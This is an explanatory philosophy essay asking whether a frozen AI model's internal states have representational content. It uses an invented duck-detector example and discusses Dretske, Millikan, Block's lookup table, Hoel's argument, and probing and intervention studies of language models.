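# Does a frozen AI model have representational content? Fixed weights, training history and the ability to learn

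## What is a frozen model, and what is content?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train the network, developers run it on examples, measure how far its outputs are from the correct ones, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. When they stop adjusting the weights and put the network to use, it is a frozen model. It still answers questions, often correctly, but using it does not change its weights.

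Philosophers of mind have long asked how a physical state can be about something. A thought can be about ducks and can be wrong about them, whereas a stone isn't about anything. A state's content is what it is about. Several prominent theories connect content with learning, some with the learning a system has already done and others with the learning it can still do. Humans and many other animals normally have learned and can still learn, so the theories rarely disagree about them. They disagree about a frozen model because it has a long training history but can no longer learn, at least by changing its weights.

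### How a network learns, and what freezing stops

A model's weights are numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* gives −0.180, −0.080 and 0.191 as examples, and adds that even a specialist would struggle to tell from such numbers what the model was for. The numbers that encode an input, such as the brightness of the pixels in a photograph, pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies them by weights, combines the products and passes on the results. These intermediate results, called activations, differ for each photograph, while the weights stay the same.

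Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, writes out the training procedure for large language models, the networks behind chatbots. The model receives a stretch of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes activations layer by layer, and from the last layer it derives a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The training software compares this forecast with the token that came next in the actual text. The penalty, or loss, for each forecast is

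loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and with p = 0.1 it is about 2.3. A computation called the backward pass then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss and by how much, and an optimiser moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. Developers repeat this over a corpus of 1 to 20 trillion tokens. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text itself supplies the right token. In later stages of training, people or programs do supply judgements, such as a ranking of two replies or a check on a piece of arithmetic, but there too an error signal comes in and the weights shift.

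Freezing a model removes the backward pass and the optimiser but leaves the rest of the computation unchanged. If a user tells a frozen model that it has made a mistake, its weights don't change. According to Krishnamurthy, even the "which answer do you prefer?" prompts in chat products don't change the weights. Providers update them periodically in separate training runs.

A frozen language model's activations still change with each new input. Each token it generates is added to the text from which it computes the next. The model also stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, to avoid computing them again. Krishnamurthy treats this cache as the system's internal state, which each new token updates according to a rule defined by the fixed weights. The model can even improve at a task within one conversation, from examples or corrections in the text (in-context learning),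 but this changes only its internal state and not its weights.

Models are frozen largely for administrative reasons. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a paper on how released models might keep learning, argues that the main drawback of continued learning in deployment is the loss of certification, which matters more than the computing time. It points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. If the weights change, the approvals describe a model that is no longer in service.

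Researchers are working on alternatives, known as continual learning. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) surveys such work on language models from 2020 to early 2026. In October 2026 two Google researchers publicised a "sleep" method, in which a model holds new information in short-term components while in use, then goes offline and moves it into its long-term weights (Search Engine Journal, *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*). No shipped product is known to work this way. A lasting change doesn't have to come from a backward pass, either. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights received its own weights and some graded answers, and edited the weights directly. Its best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, though the newspaper found no independent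 replication. Cases like these show that "frozen" describes a model over some period, since the same model could have fixed weights during the day and update them at night.

### What it is for a state to be about something

Martínez's *Mental Representation* (2025) defines representations as parts of a cognitive system that stand for something else, often something outside the system, and content as whatever they stand for. Content determines when a state is correct, so a state with the content "there is a duck here" is in error if there is no duck. The state or structure that carries the content is called its vehicle. Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content* describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure with causal powers that produces behaviour. In a brain the vehicle might be a pattern of firing neurons, and in a network a pattern of activations. An engineer can record every number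 in such a pattern without knowing what content it has, or whether it has any.

Martínez separates the question of whether a state has any content from the question of which content it has. Freezing a network might remove a state's content altogether, or leave the state with a less demanding content than it would have had in a network that was still learning.

Engineers use the word "representation" more freely than philosophers do. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that in machine learning it usually means an internal encoding that a model can use, with no theory of what fixes its content. In the loosest usage that Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe in *Use and usability*, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Frozen networks clearly have representations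 in this sense, but the sense is too weak to settle whether they have representational content, because it doesn't allow for error. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing glasses that flip the image. The wearer's visual states carry just as much information about location as anyone else's, but the wearer reaches left for an object on the right, and it is natural to blame the visual system for putting the object in the wrong place.

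A state misrepresents when it occurs while what it is about is absent, or is different from how the state presents it. Many philosophers think that representation requires the capacity to misrepresent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), for example, a state can only be the belief that today is sunny if it is false on days when there is no sun. By contrast, smoke in an unspoiled forest means fire in the sense that philosophers call natural meaning. This sort of meaning never produces a falsehood, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, because if the smoke means fire, there was a fire. If a hiker draws the wrong conclusion from smoke, the error is in the hiker's thought.

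The relation of smoke to fire is an example of indication. Martínez gives the usual probabilistic definition, on which A indicates B if B is more probable given A than it is otherwise:

P(B | A) > P(B)

The philosopher Fred Dretske, who based a theory of content on indication, at first required a perfect correlation, with P(B | A) = 1. The weaker definition, which requires only that A raise the probability of B, is more realistic, but it is symmetrical. If smoke raises the probability of fire, then fire raises the probability of smoke. Representation is not symmetrical, since a thought about a duck represents the duck without the duck representing the thought.

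Another problem is that a single state indicates many things at once. Suppose that dogs set off a certain state in someone's brain, and that foxes in bad light set it off too. If the state is about dogs, then it is mistaken when a fox sets it off. But the state could equally well be about dogs-or-foxes, in which case there is no mistake. Any apparent error can be explained away like this, by adding its cause to the things the state is about. Jerry Fodor made this famous as the disjunction problem. "Indeterminacy problem" is a wider label, since some of the rival contents are not disjunctions like dogs-or-foxes. For example, a dog affects the brain through reflected light and an image on the retina, and a theory of content has to explain why the state is about the dog and not the image.

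Philosophers have offered many solutions, but none commands general agreement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers says he thinks none of the main approaches gives a remotely plausible theory covering all mental states. Using one of these theories to decide whether a frozen model has content therefore means applying a disputed theory to an unusual case, and the result can be evidence about the theory as much as about the model.

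Having content also requires less than having beliefs, understanding or consciousness. Theories of content apply, at least in outline, to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Representation* calls sub-personal informational states, which belong to parts of a system and not to the person as a whole. A state in the early visual system, for example, may represent an edge without the person believing anything about edges. A belief must have content and also work with desires and other beliefs to guide reasoning and action. Knowledge requires still more, and Baker and colleagues note that philosophers generally ask how the knower acquired a representation as well as whether it is true. Understanding presumably requires some command of concepts, which many theorists connect with an ability to recombine them. As Martínez describes this ability, a system that can represent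 that a is F and that b is G can also represent that a is G and that b is F. A network without this ability could still have an inner state that is about ducks.

Whether a model has content is a separate question from whether it is conscious, in the sense of having felt experience. Some philosophers would reject this separation because they ground content in consciousness. The theories for which a frozen model poses a problem, however, explain content through causes, functions or learning, without appealing to experience.

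### Two copies of a duck detector

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, describes a system that mistakes a plastic decoy for a duck. It has learned to expect a duck to float, quack and have feathers. The decoy floats but doesn't quack, and this mismatch between expected and actual input (a prediction error) prompts a revision. The following example is similar and uses invented numbers.

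Given the question "Is this a duck?", a network outputs yes when an internal state, D, fires and no otherwise. It also predicts the sounds and movements that will follow. D fires for 95% of ducks, 90% of plastic decoys and 2% of other birds. Pond one has 50 ducks and 50 other birds, and the network does well there. The developers then copy the network, freeze one copy and leave the other connected to its training procedure. They move both to pond two, which has 50 ducks and 50 decoys.

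On pond two, both copies at first respond positively to nearly every object and predict quacking from objects that stay silent. These failed predictions have no lasting effect on the frozen copy. The learning copy isn't told which objects are plastic, but each failed prediction produces an error signal that changes its weights. Over time, D's response to decoys in this copy falls from 90% to 5%, while its response to ducks is assumed to stay the same.

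| | Pond one, before copying | Pond two, frozen copy | Pond two, learning copy after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected firings of D for ducks | 47.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Expected firings of D for other objects | 1 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Share of D's firings that are for ducks | 98% | 51% | 95% |
| Correct answers | 96.5% | 52.5% | 95% |

The two ponds together hold 100 ducks, 50 other birds and 50 decoys. Before any further learning, D fires for 141 of these objects. Ducks are 50% of the objects and 67% of those that set off D, while decoys are 25% of the objects and 32% of those that set it off. By the definitions above, D therefore indicates both ducks and decoys. Ducks and decoys together are 75% of the objects and 99% of those that set off D. If a state's content were whatever it indicates best, D's content would be "duck or decoy" rather than "duck". Dretske's strict standard does not make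 the content "duck" either, because even on pond one about 2% of D's firings are for other birds.

The philosophical question is whether D has content that does not depend on how anyone reads the output. The sentence "Is this a duck?" doesn't settle this, because it gets its meaning from its users. They have a convention for the word "duck", just as they have one for the sign "%". By that convention, yes is the wrong answer for a decoy, but the error doesn't show whether D has such content.

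### What could make D about ducks

Past training is one candidate for what gives D its content. History-based theories hold that what selection or training shaped a state to do determines its content, and training kept the weights that produce D because D helped the network answer questions about ducks correctly.

Another candidate is present organisation, meaning what sets D off now and what D leads to, such as the expectation of quacking and the answer "yes". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions one such view, conceptual role semantics, which Piantadosi and Hill have applied to language models. On such views, a state or word gets its meaning from its relations to others in the same system.

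The remaining candidate is the ability to learn. A system has a learning disposition if it tends to change lastingly in response to evidence of error. On Buckner's forward-looking theory, a state is about whatever the system's own error correction would lead it to track better. For the learning copy on pond two, that seems to be ducks.

At the moment of freezing, the two copies have the same weights, and the same input produces the same activations in both. This doesn't guarantee that they have the same content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on teleological theories, many philosophers allow that the thoughts of two exact physical replicas can refer to different things because their surroundings or learning histories differ. But these copies share their history up to that moment, and they are beside the same pond. Neither past training nor present organisation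 distinguishes them, unless the training procedure counts as part of the organisation. They differ in that only the unfrozen copy will change in response to an error.

When the first decoy appears in front of both copies, before any weight has changed, D fires in each, and every number in the two copies is the same. If D means "duck" in the learning copy but only "duck or decoy" in the frozen one, the same response to the same decoy is a mistake in the learning copy and correct in the frozen one.

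## Do correct answers show that a model has content?

On pond one the duck detector answers 96.5% of questions correctly, and the frozen copy would go on doing so for as long as it stayed there. This accuracy alone does not show that anything inside the detector is about ducks, because a long enough list of stored answers could do equally well, and most people would not say that a list has thoughts. Inferring content from correct answers therefore requires knowing something about how the system produces them. Researchers can find some of this out by reading and altering a model's activations while the weights stay fixed.

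### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that could pass for a person in an hour of typed conversation. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one party's remarks are all sensible. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches the list for conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. If the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types out the fourth sentence of one of them, and so on. It gives a sensible reply to anything the interrogator types, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of and put on the list.

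Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, which need not resemble a human's. He thinks Martians with quite different minds could be intelligent, and so could a machine whose makers had given it general methods of learning and problem-solving. He admits that he can't say exactly what his own machine lacks, beyond a "richness" of processing that may have to do with applying abstract principles.

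Block considers the objection that the machine couldn't discuss the latest news, and replies that an intelligent Robinson Crusoe couldn't either. So being out of date isn't what disqualifies the machine from being intelligent. The same reply could be made for a frozen model whose training data stop at some date.

Block is discussing intelligence, by which he means something like thought or reason, and a system could have content without being intelligent. The sentences on the list, like the question put to the duck detector, get their meaning from people. If the machine has no other content, correct answers are not enough for a system to have content of its own.

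Some philosophers think that such a machine would have a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar imagines a version that controls a human body from a workbook of spreadsheets. At each moment a computer looks up the state of the body's senses in the open sheet, which gives a movement to carry out and the sheet to open next. Pelczar argues that this system has beliefs and desires. He takes a person's beliefs to be whichever features of the brain are primarily responsible for the behaviour that others treat as evidence of belief. He says these features are the brain's input-output properties, which the workbook shares. He accepts that identifying beliefs with the inner features that support those properties would block his argument, but he thinks nobody has given a good reason to require any particular inner features.

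David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, whom Pelczar quotes, offer one such reason. They object that the machine is static, because someone has written down its responses in advance and only the active entry varies. A frozen network might seem to have the same defect, since its weights stay fixed while its activations vary. Pelczar answers that the workbook's later responses do depend on its earlier inputs, which determine which sheet is open. He also says it doesn't matter that the responses exist in advance. If a demon had written down every possible state of someone's brain before they were born, and then used the notes to move the brain from each state to the next, that person would still have a mind. He seems right that listing the states in advance makes no difference. But the person in the example still has a brain full of interacting states, whereas the workbook has only an open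 sheet, so the example doesn't show that inner organisation is unnecessary. And even if the workbook as a whole has beliefs, it doesn't follow that any particular state inside it is about anything, which is the question about D.

Nobody could build these machines. Block considers the objection that, with 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and 100 of them in an hour's conversation, the list would need (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is targeting a claim about the concept of intelligence. But the numbers matter if we want to know how an actual model works. Even if the duck detector received only 10-by-10-pixel black-and-white pictures, a complete table would need 2^100 entries, or about 10^30.

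Søgaard (2025) points out in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that most language models can likewise memorise only a small fraction of their training data. They also handle text that wasn't in that data, and he concludes that they must rely on semantics to guess missing words. That conclusion is a little hasty, since a model that isn't a lookup table may still rely on a superficial correlation, such as the one between ducks and the reeds in the background of most duck photographs. Correct answers to new questions are good evidence that a model isn't using a stored list, but they don't show what it is doing instead.

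### Replacing a model with a table

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) uses lookup tables in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* to argue that language models in ordinary use are not conscious, and that this may be because they don't keep learning. If the same argument worked for content, it would count against the view that frozen models have content.

Hoel begins with how scientists test a theory of consciousness. They use the theory to predict a system's experience from its inner workings, and they compare the prediction with the experience they infer from its behaviour, such as its verbal reports. The argument then runs as follows:

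1. Suppose that scientists swap the system for another with different workings but the same inputs and outputs. They will infer the same experience as before. If the theory now predicts a different one, prediction and inference no longer match, and a theory that produces such mismatches across the board is false.
2. If a theory's predictions depend only on inputs and outputs, no experiment could ever produce a mismatch. An example is the theory that whatever acts conscious is conscious. Hoel calls such theories trivial.
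3. A lookup table has no workings that could support a prediction of consciousness, apart from the input-output function itself. Only a trivial theory could therefore make it conscious. Assuming that trivial theories are false, the table isn't conscious.
4. A sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer can approximate a language model's input-output function as closely as anyone likes, and a table can reproduce that network's function. This gives a chain of replacements from the model to the network to the table.
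5. A theory on which the model is conscious either makes the table conscious too, in which case it is trivial, or relies on something that changes along the chain, such as the number of layers. In the latter case the replacements produce mismatches, and the theory is false.

Hoel argues that humans may escape this problem because they learn continually. If f is a system's input-output function, Δf is the change that learning makes to it. For a static system Δf = 0, so the same input always gives the same output, apart from randomness. A table that matched a person would soon stop matching as the person learned. Scientists could give the table the person's whole history as an additional input, but then its inputs would differ from the person's. They could also keep making new tables, but they would have to re-examine the person each time to see what had changed.

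Hoel argues that theories based on learning aren't trivial either, because a system can change in ways that don't yet show in its behaviour. He adds that a system must be learning whenever it is conscious, since a static system could replace it during any gap in its learning. In his view, a chatbot that receives the earlier conversation again with each new message is using external memory, not learning. He regards continual learning as at most a necessary condition for consciousness, and allows that there may be other ways out of the dilemma.

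Hoel, who developed the dilemma in earlier work with Johannes Kleiner, answers two responses to it. One critic held that a functionalist theory's predictions should change with what scientists infer from behaviour. Hoel replies that this makes the theory trivial. Others have suggested testing theories only on humans and ignoring contradictory reports from artificial substitutes. Hoel accepts that this might be possible, but points out that it also removes any reason to treat a language model's behaviour as evidence that the model is conscious.

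Step 5 looks weaker than Hoel suggests. Suppose a theory implies that the model is conscious and the table is not. The table's reports falsify this theory only if they are good evidence that the table is conscious, but in step 3 Hoel holds that the table isn't conscious, whatever it reports. Someone who opens the box and finds a table has a reason to discount its reports, as in Block's example, and can keep the theory without ignoring all non-human behaviour. Hoel could still make the argument with the one-layer network. It computes in much the same way as the model, and its reports are harder to dismiss.

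Pelczar's workbook also poses a problem for the claim that learners escape the argument. It can respond differently to the same input at different times, because its earlier inputs determine which sheet is open. Pelczar gives it many sheets because a system with only one couldn't learn. The workbook isn't static by Hoel's definition, and it doesn't receive its history as an extra input. Hoel allows that a replacement for a learner could itself learn through changes to internal memory, so he would presumably have to count the workbook as a learner. In that case, Δf doesn't distinguish a brain from a very large list, and anyone who bases consciousness on learning has to specify what sort of inner change is needed.

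Even if Hoel's argument works for consciousness, it doesn't transfer easily to content. Hoel assumes that behaviour supplies the theory-neutral evidence for consciousness in systems like language models, so a replacement with the same behaviour leaves that evidence unchanged. Researchers who study content can also alter a state inside a model and see whether its answers change as they should if the state is about a particular thing. If the state is about ducks, altering it should affect many answers that depend on whether a duck is there, whereas altering one entry in a table affects only the answer stored in that entry. A network and a table with the same inputs and outputs can therefore give quite different results when their internal states are altered.

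The charge of triviality is also less damaging here. Pelczar treats beliefs, unlike conscious experience, as things that people posit to explain behaviour. Someone who thinks that content consists in having the right inputs and outputs may be wrong, but isn't leaving out an experience that behaviour is supposed to reveal. A supporter of a history-based theory wouldn't expect present behaviour alone to settle whether a model has content.

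### Reading and editing a frozen model

Othello-GPT is an early example of a model whose internal states researchers have both read and altered. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how Li and colleagues trained it in 2022 on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs. The training data were lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, the model tended to give legal moves a high probability. Othello has far too many possible games for the model to have memorised them all, so the researchers looked for signs that it kept track of the board.

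They did this with probes, which are separate and usually very simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty and were wrong only 1.7% of the time, so the activations indicate the state of the board.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model itself uses the information. Goldstein and Levinstein imagine that Othello-GPT's activations contain only the list of moves so far. A powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello in its own training and reconstruct the board from that list. The probe would then have computed the board even though the model didn't keep track of it.

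To rule this out, researchers change the activations and watch the output, a method called causal intervention. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified illustration, the probe relies on one number in the activations, which is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. The researcher gives the model a game in which the square is black, changes the 1 to −1 partway through the computation, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now favours the moves that would be legal with a white disc there, the later layers are using that number to track the square. Goldstein and Levinstein take the work on Othello-GPT as evidence that the model's outputs depend on its internal states in this way.

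None of this requires learning. The researcher alters the activations for one run, and the fixed weights carry the effect through to the output. A frozen model can therefore use its internal states, in the sense that they systematically affect what it does.

Results from ordinary language models are less clear. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024). They gave models a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. In certain layers, the network added a particular vector, or list of numbers, to its activations, which changed the answer it would have given from "Poland" to "Warsaw".

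The researchers then extracted the vector and inserted it while the models were processing other prompts, at points where they would otherwise have produced a country's name. Adding it to the activations for China gave "Beijing", adding it to those for Somalia gave "Mogadishu", and it worked for many other countries too. Often, though, it moved the right city up the model's ranking of possible next words without putting it first, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. It failed less often on some other tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense. The models seem to have a fairly general way of getting from countries to capitals, but the vector is evidently only part of it.

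### Information that a model doesn't use

Sometimes a probe finds information that makes no difference to the model's output. Baker and colleagues distinguish several ways this can happen. The information may be irrelevant to the system's goals. For example, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food. The information may be relevant but in a form that later processing can't easily use, like the information about objects' identity in the retina. Or it may be relevant and easy to use but still have no effect on behaviour. They also note that relevance can change, since wall texture becomes important to a rat looking for a place to climb out.

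The philosopher Robert Cummins and colleagues argue that a system can carry content that it doesn't yet exploit. A frozen model may never be able to exploit such content. Suppose the duck detector has another state, G, which fires for shiny plastic, but the weights from G to the rest of the network are zero. This makes no difference on pond one, which has no plastic. On pond two, the learning copy's failed predictions change those weights until G suppresses D, which is one way D's response to decoys could fall from 90% to 5%. The frozen copy also has G, and a probe could read "plastic" from it, but G never affects that copy's answers.

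If content can go unused, G is about plastic in both copies, and freezing only prevents the frozen copy from using that content. If content requires use, G has no content in the frozen copy and gains content in the learning copy as the weights change. The first view makes the learning copy's improvement easy to describe, since the copy starts using content it already had. But we could equally say that it starts using *information* it already had. Because information is so common, this explanation doesn't need G to have been about plastic all along.

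It is also hard to show that a frozen model can't use a state. An activation that has no effect with one prompt may have one with another, since the fixed weights determine a response to every possible input. G is an extreme case, in which the weights block every route to the output.

### When is a used state wrong?

Jacqueline Harding proposes three criteria for a state of a language model to represent a property: information, use and misrepresentation. Probes can test for information, and interventions can test for use. Misrepresentation requires that the state could be wrong, which is harder to test because it needs a standard of correctness. According to Williams, Harding is willing to let researchers stipulate the task against which they measure success.

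This is a sensible way to run an experiment, but it doesn't solve the indeterminacy problem. Researchers could stipulate that D's task is to detect ducks, or to detect things that look like ducks. An intervention wouldn't distinguish between these, because switching D off would change the answer to "no" in either case.

Williams considers whether the relations among a model's states could do better. On the type of theory that he examines, a set of internal states represents a set of things partly because the two have the same structure. There is a mapping m from states to things such that, whenever two states a and b stand in some relation R, the corresponding things stand in a relation S:

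if R(a, b), then S(m(a), m(b))

Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that some language models trained only on text tended to produce similar patterns of activation for words for similar colours. The match between the similarities in activation and those between the colours was modest but statistically significant.

But such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the match. Its processing has to be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success has to depend on how well those relations match the ones outside. The frog's brain may meet the first condition, but it fails the second, because its success in catching flies doesn't depend on the match with the asteroids.

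The second condition is difficult to check in a language model, because the structure of text often resembles the structure of the world. For example, people tend to use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model's colour states might match the colours only because they match the way people write about them. Williams suggests testing cases in which patterns in text differ from the facts. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital. Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit either the actual capitals or the most common word pairs. If fitting them to the capitals improved the model's performance more than fitting them to the word pairs, this would be evidence that the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

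An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023), which Williams also describes, comes close to this. They trained probes to read cities' latitude and longitude from the activations of two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations for each city towards or away from the values the probe associated with its true location, and asked the models which country the city was in. Pushing the activations away made the answers much worse, and pushing them closer made the answers slightly better. This suggests that the models use something related to geography. But the researchers didn't compare this adjustment with one based on word patterns. They also scored the answers for truth, although the models had been trained only to predict text.

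This last point affects what counts as a mistake. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone has heard the news and nobody has retrained the model. The model still answers "Warsaw", which is now wrong if its task is to name capitals but still right if its task is to predict what people write.

A system's current performance doesn't settle which task it has. On pond two the frozen duck detector gets 52.5% of its answers right, compared with the 50% it would get by always answering yes. If D were about ducks only while it helped the network tell ducks from other things, it would lose most of its claim to be about ducks when the developers moved the network to pond two. Yet we would expect a state that is about ducks to be wrong on a pond full of decoys. Williams avoids this result by taking the standard of success from the training that established the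 model's behaviour, which doesn't change when the model moves to another pond.

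## If training history fixes content, does freezing change anything?

On history-based theories, the standard of success comes from training. Freezing a model doesn't change its training history, so it seems roughly right that the model keeps whatever content it had when training ended. The reasons differ from theory to theory, though, and on one early version the end of learning matters a good deal because it makes error possible.

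### Dretske's learning period

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. By his strict standard, a signal carries the information that something is so only if it makes that certain. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. Dretske (1983) explains in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* that the receiver's prior knowledge can contribute to this certainty, but must not be enough by itself.

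Dretske had three reasons for insisting on certainty. If a probability of 90% were enough, a signal could carry the information that a bird is a duck and the information that it is asleep, by making each 91% likely, and still not make it 90% likely that the bird is a sleeping duck. Information would also be lost along a chain of signals, even if each link met the threshold. And he saw no way to choose a threshold below 100% that wasn't arbitrary.

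Information in this sense is never false, so Dretske used concept learning to explain how beliefs can be. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, with feedback, until a type of internal state in the child responds consistently to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, states of that type represent things as birds. If an aeroplane later triggers one and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief, because that type of state developed to carry the information that something is a bird. Dretske compared this to blue ink on a map, which means water even where a careless mapmaker has used it for dry land.

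The duck detector seems to fit this account well. D acquires the content "duck" on pond one. When a decoy sets it off on pond two, D misrepresents the decoy as a duck, whether or not anyone will correct it.

### Does freezing end the learning period?

Jerry Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and elsewhere that no principled line separates the learning period from what comes after it. Children don't stop learning what birds are on a particular day, and adults go on correcting one another. Buckner adds that experts can keep improving for decades. The theory needs a line because a response made during learning helps determine a state's content, while the same response made afterwards can be an error. If a child calls an aeroplane a bird on Tuesday and her lessons ended on Monday, she has made a mistake. If her lessons ended on Wednesday, the aeroplane is part of her training, and the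 state may have come to mean "bird or aeroplane".

Fodor also argued that a line between the lessons and later use wouldn't be enough. Even if no aeroplane appeared during the lessons, if one had, the child would have called it a "bird". It is then hard to see why the lessons connected the child's state with birds and not with birds-or-aeroplanes.

A frozen model has a clear line between learning and later use. Its weights last changed at a moment the developers could look up in a log, and no input since then has affected them. In this respect it fits the 1981 theory better than any child does.

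Error is easier to explain in the frozen copy than in the learning copy, which is surprising because one might expect a system to need the ability to learn in order to be wrong. The frozen copy's learning period is over when the first decoy appears, so its response can be a mistake. The learning copy is still in its learning period, so its response to the same decoy is part of the history that gives D its content. On a strict reading, D can't yet mean "duck" in the learning copy, because it has fired for something else during learning.

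The line is sharp but arbitrary, because its position depends on the developers' timetable and not on anything about D. Developers also save copies during a training run, and each copy is frozen while the run continues, so the same weights can be past the end of learning in the saved copy and in the middle of it in the run. A freeze can also be temporary. Suppose the developers freeze the detector in June and resume training in December. If the learning period only paused, whether D's response to a decoy in August was a mistake depends on what the developers decided four months later.

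It might be better to draw the line where the learner succeeds. Dretske says that the child has the concept once it can tell birds from other animals, though later experience may refine the concept. This line doesn't depend on freezing. Both copies could have crossed it on pond one, and both would then be wrong about the decoy. But success comes in degrees. The detector was right 96.5% of the time on pond one, and if every threshold for information below certainty is arbitrary, a threshold for having learned a concept seems no less arbitrary.

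Freezing also doesn't help with Fodor's point about what would have happened. Dretske discusses the similar problem of why a child who learns to recognise water doesn't acquire the concept of oxygen instead, since everything that carries the information that a substance is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. He answers that we can test the child with rust or air, which contain oxygen but aren't water, and the child won't respond. If we similarly test D with a decoy on its last day of training, it will probably fire. By Dretske's test, then, pond one made D sensitive to the look of a duck, and it makes no difference when the developers stopped training.

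### Why the weights are as they are

Dretske's 1988 book, *Explaining Behavior*, relies less on a boundary between learning and use. It focuses on why a system has the internal connections it does. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate this with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. One explanation is that the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started a motor. These triggering causes don't explain why anyone connected the thermostat to the garage door rather than the furnace. The structuring cause explains that choice. Perhaps the friend wanted to cool the house, or to let the dog out in warm weather.

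Dretske's main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state of the rat's brain, C, already indicates that the light is on, but at first it has no effect on the lever-pressing movement, M. The rat presses the lever by chance while the light is on and gets food. After enough repetitions, C comes to cause M because C indicated that the light was on. If the food hadn't depended on the light, this connection wouldn't have formed. Dretske concludes that C has acquired the function of indicating the light and so represents it. C can also misrepresent, because things can fail to perform their functions.

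The triggering causes of the duck detector's answer are the light from the object, the resulting activations and the firing of D. The structuring cause is the training that gave the network its weights. The optimiser strengthened the connection from D to "yes" because D usually fired when there was a duck and "yes" was the correct answer. Turning off the optimiser doesn't change why the connection was strengthened, just as an electrician's retirement doesn't change why the thermostat opens the garage door.

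When the first decoy appears, the structuring causes are the same in both copies, so either both are right or both are wrong. They can differ later. After some time on pond two, the learning copy has the weights it has partly because its predictions of quacking failed for decoys. The case that D is about ducks may then be stronger for that copy. The frozen copy keeps whatever content D had when the developers made the copy.

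Lockery and Stich point out that the thermostat is not a very interesting example of a structuring cause, because the person who wired it already had beliefs and goals. The duck detector is a better example because nobody chose C or D, both of which came out of a learning process that responded to results. Its developers did choose what to train it for, but an experimenter also chose when to feed the rat.

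A bigger difference between the rat and the network is that the rat has a state that indicates the light before training starts, and training connects that state to a movement. In a neural network, the backward pass adjusts both the weights that produce D and the weights that carry its effects to the output, so training largely creates the indicator it puts to use. This doesn't seem to damage Dretske's explanation, although it means there may be no particular moment at which training recruits D. Lockery and Stich think the explanation fits what is known about conditioning in animals but misses necessary features of human mental representation. If they are right, D could have content in the sense that a trained rat's states do, without having the content of a human thought about ducks.

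### Functions that outlast learning

Ruth Millikan developed another influential account of function, beginning with *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984). On her account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because past hearts' pumping helps explain why hearts exist today. She explains what a representation means by looking at the systems that use it, which she calls consumers. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving in response to slaps has helped beavers only when there was danger. This holds even if many slaps are false alarms, as long as the true ones helped often enough to keep the practice going.

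D's consumers are the later parts of the network, which output "yes" and predict quacking. During training these outputs were correct when a duck was there, which helps explain why the optimiser kept the weights. So D is about ducks, even though 49% of its firings on pond two are for decoys. It doesn't have to be reliable on pond two, just as a nervous beaver's slap means danger even when there is none.

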